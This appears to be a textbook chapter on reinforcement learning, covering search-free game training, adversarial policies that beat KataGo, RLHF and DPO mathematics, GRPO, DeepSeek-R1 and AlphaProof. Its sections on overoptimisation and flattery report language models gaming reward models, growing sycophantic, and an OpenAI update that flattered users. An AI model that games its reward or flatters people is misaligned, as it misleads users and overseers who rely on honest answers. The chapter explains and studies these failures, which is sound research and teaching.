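In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), a DeepMind team trained a network with 270 million weights to play chess without looking ahead. The network learned from Stockfish's evaluations of positions from 10 million human games, and reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Its training still depended on search, because Stockfish searched to produce those evaluations and the network stored a compressed version of them.

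### Learning values without tree search

The 2026 study by Boige and colleagues asks whether the tree search is needed during training. Their method, approximate value iteration, looks one move ahead and trains the network toward

target = max [R(s, a) − γV(s′)],

where the maximum is over the legal moves, R is the reward and s′ is the position after the move. The minus sign is there because V(s′) is the value for the opponent. If three moves lead to positions worth 0.2, −0.1 and −0.4 to the opponent, the target is 0.4. The program plays against itself by the ε-greedy rule, with ε = 0.3, and trains on samples from a replay memory.

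This is close to the Q-learning described earlier, and it contains all three ingredients of the deadly triad, so the team had good reason to expect it to fail. They tested it on Connect Four and 7×7 Hex. Perfect solvers exist for both games, so they could compare each estimate with the position's true value, which isn't possible in chess or full-sized Go. For each game, they trained 20 networks this way, and five AlphaZero networks for each of several search sizes between 32 and 512 simulations. Both methods used the same number of training positions and updates.

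None of the 20 runs diverged in either game, and their values were more accurate than AlphaZero's even at 512 simulations. The table gives the results of direct matches, scored 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

| Game | Network evaluations per move, value iteration | Network evaluations per move, AlphaZero | Average score of value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | at most 7 | 512 | −0.09 ± 0.04 |
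| Hex (7×7) | at most 49 | 512 | 0.38 ± 0.09 |

The simpler method, value iteration, narrowly lost at Connect Four and clearly won at Hex, and it used far less computation in both. Its values may be more accurate partly because it tries to estimate the value under perfect play, which is what the solvers measure, while AlphaZero's value network predicts the results of its own self-play games, including their exploratory moves. SARSA and Q-learning differ in a similar way on the cliff. But value iteration's values also helped in practice, since AlphaZero's search made fewer mistakes when Boige and colleagues had it use them instead of its own.

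They hypothesize that training is stable because the players alternate turns. In a two-player game, a position that looks too good for one player makes the previous position look too bad for the other, so errors may partly cancel instead of building up as they do in ordinary Q-learning.

On the larger games, Othello and 9×9 Go, the method trained stably, but its one-move lookahead lost to MiniZero, an existing program running 200 simulations per move. MiniZero played better when its search used the values the method had learned. The study did not test chess or full-sized Go. It makes a reasonable case that search matters more for choosing moves than for learning values, at least in small games, and that developers may have given up on simpler training too early.

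### Programs trained to beat KataGo

A program that beats every human and every other program can still have serious weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. KataGo's weights stayed fixed, and the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies while searching. The adversary received a reward only for winning.

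The first successful adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the strict scoring rules that computers use. Critics objected that KataGo would have won under the rules people normally use. The team then trained another adversary that won without this technicality. It lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved, and loses a large part of the board.

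This adversary won over 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman level of search, but it played Go badly enough that amateurs could beat it. More search helped KataGo only partly, and the adversary still won about 72% of games when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move. The same strategy worked against other strong programs that the adversary had never trained against, including Leela Zero, a Go program related to Leela Chess Zero. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the strategy and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, the *Financial Times* reported in 2023.

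A plausible reason is that self-play only teaches a program to handle positions that arise against its own opponents. Such rings probably seldom arise when KataGo plays itself, so the network's values for those positions were badly wrong. Search did not correct them because the danger appears only many moves later. MENACE had a similar weakness after training against random play, although KataGo trained against a far stronger opponent.

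KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

1. Training on positions that people had constructed from known attacks, as KataGo's developers did.
2. Repeated rounds in which a new adversary trained against the program and the program then trained against the adversary.
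3. Replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer, a type of network that combines information from all over the board more directly, in case the original design caused the mistake.

Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring, so the programs had learned to recognise particular examples rather than the general pattern. Because the third defence failed too, the convolutional design alone is unlikely to be the cause of the weakness.

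KataGo still plays well in ordinary games, but its failures show that average results against normal opponents are a poor guide to the worst result against an opponent looking for mistakes. Such weaknesses should be easy to fix in Go, because developers can generate as many attacks as they like and every game has a clear result. The defences failed even there, which is discouraging for systems that face hostile users in less orderly settings.

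### Why these games suit the method

Because chess and Go have exact rules, the search can compute the position that follows any move. A robot's model of a slippery floor can be wrong, which may cause a plan based on it to fail. MuZero learns its own model, so the rules don't have to be written down, but it still needs a great deal of experience.

Programs can also play many games quickly. AlphaZero's first paper reports 44 million training games of chess in 9 hours. Rawat argues that reinforcement learning's successes depend on accurate simulators, which let researchers generate millions of attempts at almost no extra cost. A hospital learning which treatments work can't run 44 million trials or return a patient to the same starting state to try another treatment.

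Finally, the rules determine who won, so nobody has to design a reward or judge the quality of a move. Self-play adds an opponent that improves at the same rate as the program, so the program can win games as a beginner and still learn from them as an expert. Most tasks outside games lack at least one of these advantages. Formal mathematics has several, because a computer can check each step of a proof. DeepMind later used a similar combination of search and learning there in AlphaProof.

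## Training language models on human preferences

Unlike a game of chess, a summary or a piece of advice has no rules that determine how good it is. But people can often tell which of two answers is better, even when they couldn't have written the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns these comparisons into a score and trains a language model to write answers that score higher.

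### Text as a sequence of actions

In text generation, the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. Transitions involve no chance because the environment only appends the chosen token, as Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. The score usually comes once, after the last token.

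Writing an answer token by token is close to a one-step choice among whole answers. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 make an answer with a probability of 0.36. Nothing happens between tokens for the model to react to, so its policy amounts to a probability for each complete answer. Clay and colleagues call this a contextual bandit, which is like having a different row of slot machines for every prompt. Lambert says that many training programs treat the entire answer as a single action.

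With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so training only works if the model already gives good answers a reasonable probability. Treating each answer as a one-step decision also fails in a conversation, where the next state depends on the person's reply and a good question may not help until several turns later.

### Turning comparisons into scores

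People find it easier to compare two answers consistently than to give each a mark. Developers therefore collect comparisons and train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a single number, to predict them. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))].

If the two scores are equal, people prefer each answer half the time. A difference of 1 means people prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means they prefer it 88% of the time. Elo ratings work the same way, and a difference of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

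Training minimises −log P, where P is the probability the reward model assigns to the answer a person preferred. If the model scores that answer 1 point below the other, P is 27% and the loss is 1.31. The loss falls to 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the other.

Training that maximises the average score treats the scores as von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which measure how much better one outcome is than another by the gambles a person would accept. But the difference between two Bradley-Terry scores depends only on how reliably people choose one answer over the other. If 99% of raters prefer an answer with a spelling mistake corrected, the two versions' scores differ by ln 99 ≈ 4.6. If only 73% prefer a medical answer with a wrong dose corrected, because the others miss the error, the scores differ by about 1, even though the dose matters far more.

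Doubling every utility also leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but doubling every Bradley-Terry score can raise the predicted chance that a person prefers one response to another from 73% to 88%. Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't show whether a good poem deserves a higher score than a good recipe.

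With a single rater, the scores could still be noisy measurements of utility, if the rater makes fewer mistakes when the gap in utility is larger. That interpretation is harder to defend when many raters are pooled, because a score difference of 1 can mean that every rater leans slightly toward A, or that 73% firmly prefer A and 27% firmly prefer B. Pooled preferences can also form a cycle. If three raters rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No utility function fits these preferences, and the Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score. A pooled score is therefore closer to the forecast of a vote than to anyone's utility, and it gives no extra weight to raters who care more.

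### From backflips to InstructGPT

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without showing them the true reward. People watched pairs of clips of an agent's behaviour, each lasting one or two seconds, and chose the better clip. They could also call the clips equal or impossible to compare, and the team discarded the incomparable pairs. A reward model learned to predict these choices while the agent trained on the model's scores, and the agent's new behaviour supplied clips for further comparisons.

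With 700 comparisons, the agent did nearly as well in eight robot tasks as it did when trained on the true reward. With 5,500, it learned a good deal in most of seven Atari games, although it never got past the first level of Qbert. It also learned to make a one-legged robot do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour to make.

The team had to keep collecting comparisons during training. When they collected them all at the start, the agent in Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, and kept rallies going indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the agent's early play, and the agent maximised that part.

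Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the approach to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three stages:

1. Demonstrations: GPT-3 learned to imitate good answers, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. Reward model: for 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of nine gives 36 comparisons. A model with 6 billion weights learned to predict them.
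3. Policy optimisation: the model wrote answers to 31,000 prompts, and PPO raised their scores, with a KL penalty for moving away from the model produced by the first stage.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Nobody had trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, so a comparison with the model trained only on demonstrations better shows the contribution of the last two stages. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to that model 73% of the time. In tasks that should use only the supplied text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. Measures of social bias did not improve. Scores on some standard language tests fell, but the team recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction into the training.

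The contractors agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, so even a perfect reward model could not have predicted every choice. A separate group who had supplied no training data liked InstructGPT about as much as the original group did, which suggests that the model had not just learned the original group's quirks. Ouyang and colleagues say the model is aligned to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and do not claim that it is aligned to human values in general.

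### The KL penalty and the best policy

A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from. The KL penalty keeps the policy near them. Training maximises

Σ π(y)r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)],

where y is an answer to a given prompt, π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. The second sum is the KL divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the program can charge the penalty token by token.

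The best policy turns out to have a simple form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the score:

r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π*(y)]. The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

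Take two equally likely answers with scores of 1 and 0.

| β | Probability of the better answer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 |

With β = 0.5, always giving the better answer would score 1 − 0.5 ln 2 ≈ 0.65 after the penalty, while giving it 88% of the time scores about 0.72. The result also depends on the reference model. If that model gave the better answer 1% of the time instead of 50%, the same β would raise the rate only to about 7%.

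### Direct preference optimisation

The equation for r(y) also shows how to skip the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so β log Z cancels. If people preferred answer w to answer l, the policy itself implies that they would do so with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)), where Δ = β log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β log[π(l)/π_ref(l)].

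Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the policy to minimise −log P over the recorded comparisons. In the example with β = 0.5, the two answers have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 and implied scores of 0.28 and −0.72. The scores differ by 1, so the policy implies the same 73% that a separate reward model would have predicted.

During training, DPO needs only the policy and a frozen reference model. It doesn't use a critic or generate new answers. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on models of up to 6 billion weights and found that it did at least as well as PPO in summarisation and dialogue.

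The two methods share an ideal solution, but they can produce different policies when the data are limited. DPO in its basic form learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so it never gets feedback on mistakes the policy starts making later. It also controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers. If both start at 0.10, and the preferred answer falls to 0.08 while the other falls to 0.02, the loss improves even though the preferred answer has become less likely. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this likelihood displacement and lists it among DPO's known failures.

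### What laboratories do now

Preference training has become one part of a longer process. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. A pre-trained model first learns to imitate ideal answers written by people or existing models. It is then trained by reinforcement learning, with separate rewards for answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow OpenAI's published rules for its models, and that users like. The weight given to each reward affects how the final model behaves. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on laboratories' reports, finds that recent systems increasingly combine demonstrations, preference training, reinforcement learning with automatic checks, and transfer from stronger models.

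Some of the feedback now comes from AI. A developer writes down what a good answer should do, and a language model uses those instructions to compare answers. This is much cheaper than hiring raters, and the mathematics stays the same. But the score then predicts the AI judge's choices, so if the judge consistently favors confident answers, for example, the policy can learn to exploit that bias.

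### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is optimized too strongly against such a proxy. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then raised the proxy score, either with PPO or by sampling n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, and tracked the gold score as they did so.

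The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gold score followed

- d(a − b d) for the best of n answers,
- d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, for example, best-of-n would peak at d = 2.5. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak would come at about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

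Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Larger policies gained less from training, but their gold scores peaked at about the same distance as those of smaller policies. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance, so in these experiments it had an effect similar to stopping training early. The team warns that this result may depend on their settings.

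Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy is true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise follow bell curves of the same width, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better than average. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but choosing higher-scoring answers still improves quality. For quality to fall, the proxy has to be systematically wrong about the answers it rates highest.

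The best-policy formula shows how this can happen. An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has three answers with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reference model gives them probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. The proxy is 0.6 times the quality, plus 0.4 for an irrelevant feature that only the third answer has, so the answers score 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

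| | Probability of the third answer | Average proxy score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first the policy mostly moves from the second answer to the first, which is a real improvement. Under more pressure it moves to the third, which was so rare that raters might never have seen it. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, finding that a proxy that ranks only the best 10% of answers correctly can still guide training well, whereas errors among the best answers cause a collapse. The curve doesn't always have this shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm.

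DPO has the same problem, even though it drops the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the independent measure and found that win rates for DPO and similar methods also peak and then decline. The curves follow nearly the same formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) is a larger retest of how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. It used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and a gold model with 70 billion weights. In its theory, the achievable gain is roughly √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. When data are the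 limit, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40%. The formula fitted the experiments closely, though for the smallest proxies a plain logarithm fitted about as well. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and they left tests with human preferences to later work.

### Flattery and length

Optimisation amplifies systematic errors such as flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of comparisons published by Anthropic, in which agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Raters sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one.

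In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how training amplifies raters' mild bias towards agreement. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees with it 30% of the time. If raters prefer agreement to correction 62% of the time, agreement scores 0.5 higher. With β = 0.5, the best policy then agrees 54% of the time. If the original model had agreed only 1% of the time, the best policy would agree less than 3% of the time, so a model that rarely endorses the false belief before training is fairly safe. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting from the reward the smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing. To apply it, a developer has to recognise when an answer endorses a false belief, which is easier in arithmetic than in politics.

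A reward model may also learn to reward length itself if longer answers tend to win comparisons because they contain more information. The policy can then add words without adding information. Developers can correct the score for length, but in the 2024 study of DPO-type methods, such a correction did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. The policy can still raise its score through another feature that the score overrates.

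Developers can also try to make the score itself harder to exploit. One way is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores, so that an answer has to score well on all of them. This helps less if the models learned the same bias from the same comparisons. Another way is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers, which corrects errors as they appear, as it did in Pong. However, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each further round brings a smaller gain.

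### Noticing the turn

Since the training score keeps rising after quality has peaked, a practitioner needs a second measurement that isn't used in training. One option is to save the model at regular intervals and have people compare each saved version's answers with the reference model's. The prompts are held back from training, and the people aren't told which model wrote which answer. If the training score rises while the model wins a smaller share of these comparisons, the practitioner should return to the saved version that won the largest share. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends adversarial prompts and safety tests.

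*What Broke & Why* (2026) is a practitioner's record of a training run that rewarded behaviour resembling a good research assistant's. By step 1,000, the training score was about 0.50, but exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had dropped from 26.8% to 19.9%. Doubling the maximum answer length didn't help, because the fault was in the reward.

The KL divergence alone can give false reassurance. *Better Call Reward* (2026) follows a model trained on legal questions with a proxy reward.

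| Training step | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy on 84 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33% |

With 84 questions, chance typically moves an accuracy near 50% by about 5 points, so the result at step 30 is weak evidence of a problem. The result at step 45 is much stronger evidence, although the policy had barely changed as measured by KL. On a larger set of 320 questions, the finished model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered wrong. Its answers had also grown by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. Such features are easy to track, and changes in them can prompt a closer look.

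The second measurement also has to measure something different from the reward. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. The training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it, but the trial measured much the same approval as the new reward. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update three days later and has since been adding tests for flattery to its release process.

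## Training language models on answers that can be checked

A policy can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes, but for some tasks a program can compute the score instead. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, run code on a set of tests, or check every step of a formal proof. Researchers call this kind of score a verifiable reward. Flattery and padding don't raise it, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

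The score still covers only what the program checks. A solution with two mistakes that cancel out to give the right number earns full marks, and so does code with a bug that the tests miss.

### From eight answers to one update

Training repeats five steps:

1. Choose problems that the model solves some of the time.
2. Sample several answers to each problem from the current model.
3. Check the answers, for example scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
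4. Compare each score with the others for the same problem to get an advantage.
5. Update the policy so that answers with positive advantages become more probable.

The best-known method for the last two steps is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO drops PPO's critic and uses the group's average score as the baseline. The advantage of answer i, with score rᵢ, is

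Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.

| Answers | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| 6 wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, and the update then uses PPO's clipped objective, usually with a KL penalty. The two right answers get advantages of 1.73 each and the six wrong ones get −0.58 each. The right answers' advantages are larger in magnitude because right answers are rarer in this group, but the advantages sum to zero, since 2 × 1.73 ≈ 6 × 0.58.

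If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. When each answer is correct with probability p, the probability that a group of G answers is all correct or all wrong is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

| Chance that an answer is right | Uniform groups of 8 | Uniform groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% |
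| 10% | 43% | 19% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 90% | 43% | 19% |

This is why the difficulty of the problems matters. Larger groups of answers help with hard problems but take more compute to generate. Problems that suit the model at the start may become too easy as it improves.

Groups with both right and wrong answers don't all count equally either. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) shows that GRPO in effect weights each problem by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of answers that are right. The weight is 0.5 when half the answers are right and 0.33 when one in eight is. Without the division by the standard deviation, the weights would be 0.25 and 0.11, so the division gives very hard and very easy problems relatively more influence. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division.

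### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models trained with GRPO, and *Nature* published the research in September. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They trained the first model, R1-Zero, from a base model, skipping the usual stage of imitating good answers, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

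The prompt asked the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between markers. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted scores, one for a correct answer and one for using the markers. For mathematics, a rule compared the final answer with the known one, and for programming, the code had to pass tests. Nothing scored the reasoning itself. The team used no reward model for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit such models in large training runs.

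Each update used 16 answers to each of 32 problems, so the model learned from about 5.3 million answers in 10,400 updates. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. Both 77.9% and 86.7% are far above the average human competitor's score.

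The reasoning also grew much longer, although the reward didn't depend on length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and it suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more often. Training probably reinforced longer attempts because they had room to find and correct mistakes, and so were right more often. The growth also depended partly on a limit that Guo and colleagues set. Both length and accuracy jumped when they doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 updates, although they attribute the growth entirely to the model's own adaptation. The higher scores don't show whether the model gained new abilities or became more reliable at using those it had.

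R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the second model, R1, the team alternated imitation with reinforcement learning. The table shows scores for R1-Zero and then for R1 after each of its four training stages. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions, and AlpacaEval estimates how often people would prefer the model's answers to another model's.

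| Model or stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1: imitation of a few thousand readable examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| + reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| + imitation of reasoning and general answers | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| + reinforcement learning with checks and reward models | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

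Training on checked answers added 15 points in mathematics but did little for instruction following. The largest gain on AlpacaEval came in the last stage, which included reward models for helpfulness and safety. The team used those models for only the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 updates, because longer use led to reward hacking. R1 scored 78.8% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, below R1-Zero's 88.1%. One addition to R1's training, a reward for keeping the reasoning in a single language, slightly reduced performance in the team's tests.

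### Repairs to GRPO

Several later methods keep the group comparison but change how the update uses it. *DAPO* (2025) made four changes, each aimed at a different fault.

Models trained with GRPO often produce less varied answers, partly because clipping limits how much rare tokens can gain. With a limit of 1.2 on the ratio of new to old probability, training can push a token from 80% up to 96% before clipping removes the incentive to go further, but it can push a token at 1% only to 1.2%. DAPO raises the upper limit and leaves the lower one unchanged. It also discards groups whose answers all received the same score and samples more problems until the batch is full, so it generates some answers that it never uses.

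The other two changes concern length. GRPO usually averages over the tokens of each answer before it averages over answers. A token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens then gets only a tenth of the penalty of a token in a wrong answer of 1,000, so training does less to discourage length in wrong answers. DAPO weights all tokens in the group equally and adds a penalty for excessive length. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the length penalty makes the reward less noisy for answers that reach the length limit, since sound reasoning that is cut off would otherwise score the same as a mistake.

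Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) addresses unstable probability ratios, which are worst in mixture-of-experts models. These models use only some of their parts, called experts, for each token. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that in one such model, about 10% of the experts used for the same text changed after every update, so a token's probability could jump for reasons unrelated to its advantage. GSPO replaces the separate token ratios with their geometric mean over the whole answer. If one token in a 1,000-token answer doubles in probability and the rest stay the same, the answer's ratio is only 2^(1/1000) ≈ 1.0007. Averaged ratios stay so close to 1 that GSPO needs a much narrower clipping range than PPO. *HISPO* (2026) points out the drawback that GSPO treats a long chain of reasoning as a single unit.

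GSPO's effectiveness may come from clipping whole answers rather than from multiplying the updates by the average ratio. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes an experiment that kept the clipping but removed the multiplication. The learning curves with and without the multiplication mostly overlapped, though the test covered only one model and one set of mathematics problems.

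When a token's ratio passes the clipping limit, PPO and GRPO drop the token from further updates on that batch. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), which describes a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, attributes poor learning mainly to this. Its alternative, CISPO (clipped importance sampling policy optimisation), keeps the token but limits its weight. If a token with a positive advantage has a ratio of 3 and the limit is 1.2, GRPO ignores it, while CISPO updates it with a weight of 1.2. Lambert describes this as accepting some bias in exchange for less noise. DeepSeek had met a similar problem when training R1, where low values of the clipping parameter ε removed the gradients of too many tokens, so it set ε to 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage, compared with 0.2 in the original PPO.

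The evidence on which method is best is mixed. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which CISPO reached the highest performance after long training. In the contrastive study, which used a small model and seven mathematics tests, the base model averaged 33.5%, compared with 40.0% after training with GRPO, 41.2% with DAPO and 41.5% with CISPO. The study's new method scored 44.4%, but researchers usually tune their own method most carefully. In these results, training with any of the methods made much more difference than the choice between GRPO, DAPO and CISPO.

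### AlphaProof and the return of search

DeepSeek checked only the final answer. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, can verify a whole proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses Lean to train AlphaProof, a successor to AlphaZero. The state is the facts established so far and the goals still to prove, and an action is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof.

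Each tactic AlphaProof uses earns a reward of −1, so shorter proofs have higher returns. If a tactic splits the goal into two parts that need 3 and 5 more tactics, the return from there is −5 rather than −8, because only the longer branch counts. This encourages AlphaProof to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

A network with 3 billion weights suggests tactics and estimates the return. As in AlphaZero, a tree search uses both outputs, and the network learns from the results. Unlike AlphaZero's network, this one trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics and imitated 300,000 steps from human proofs before it began learning from search.

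A chess program can start every game from the same position, but a prover needs a supply of problems. The AlphaProof team used a language model to translate about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements. Many translations were wrong, but that did little harm in training because AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, and Lean could check the result even if the statement no longer matched the original problem.

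For each of the hardest problems, a language model generates variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof also trains on these before returning to the original. The table gives the share of problems solved from past International Mathematical Olympiads (IMO), excluding geometry, and from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. A TPU-day is one day of computing on one of Google's chips.

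| Computation per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row took 360,000 times as much computation as the first. The main training had already used about 80,000 TPU-days.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate program solved the geometry problem. Their combined score of 28 out of 42 was equal to a silver medal, one point short of gold. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days, far longer than contestants get. For problems that asked for a value as well as a proof, another language model proposed hundreds of candidates,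 and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof solved neither combinatorics problem. Combinatorics was also its weakest subject on past problems, of which it solved 20.3%.

### When guessing pays

The proof checker Lean gives no credit for an unfinished proof, but a model can earn credit on an ordinary question by guessing the answer. Whether it should guess depends on how the designer scores errors. If a model has a 20% chance of being right, a right answer earns 1 point, and "I don't know" earns 0, then guessing has the higher expected score only when a wrong answer loses less than 0.25 points.

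| Score for an error | Expected score of a guess | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 | guess |
| −1 | 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6 | abstain |

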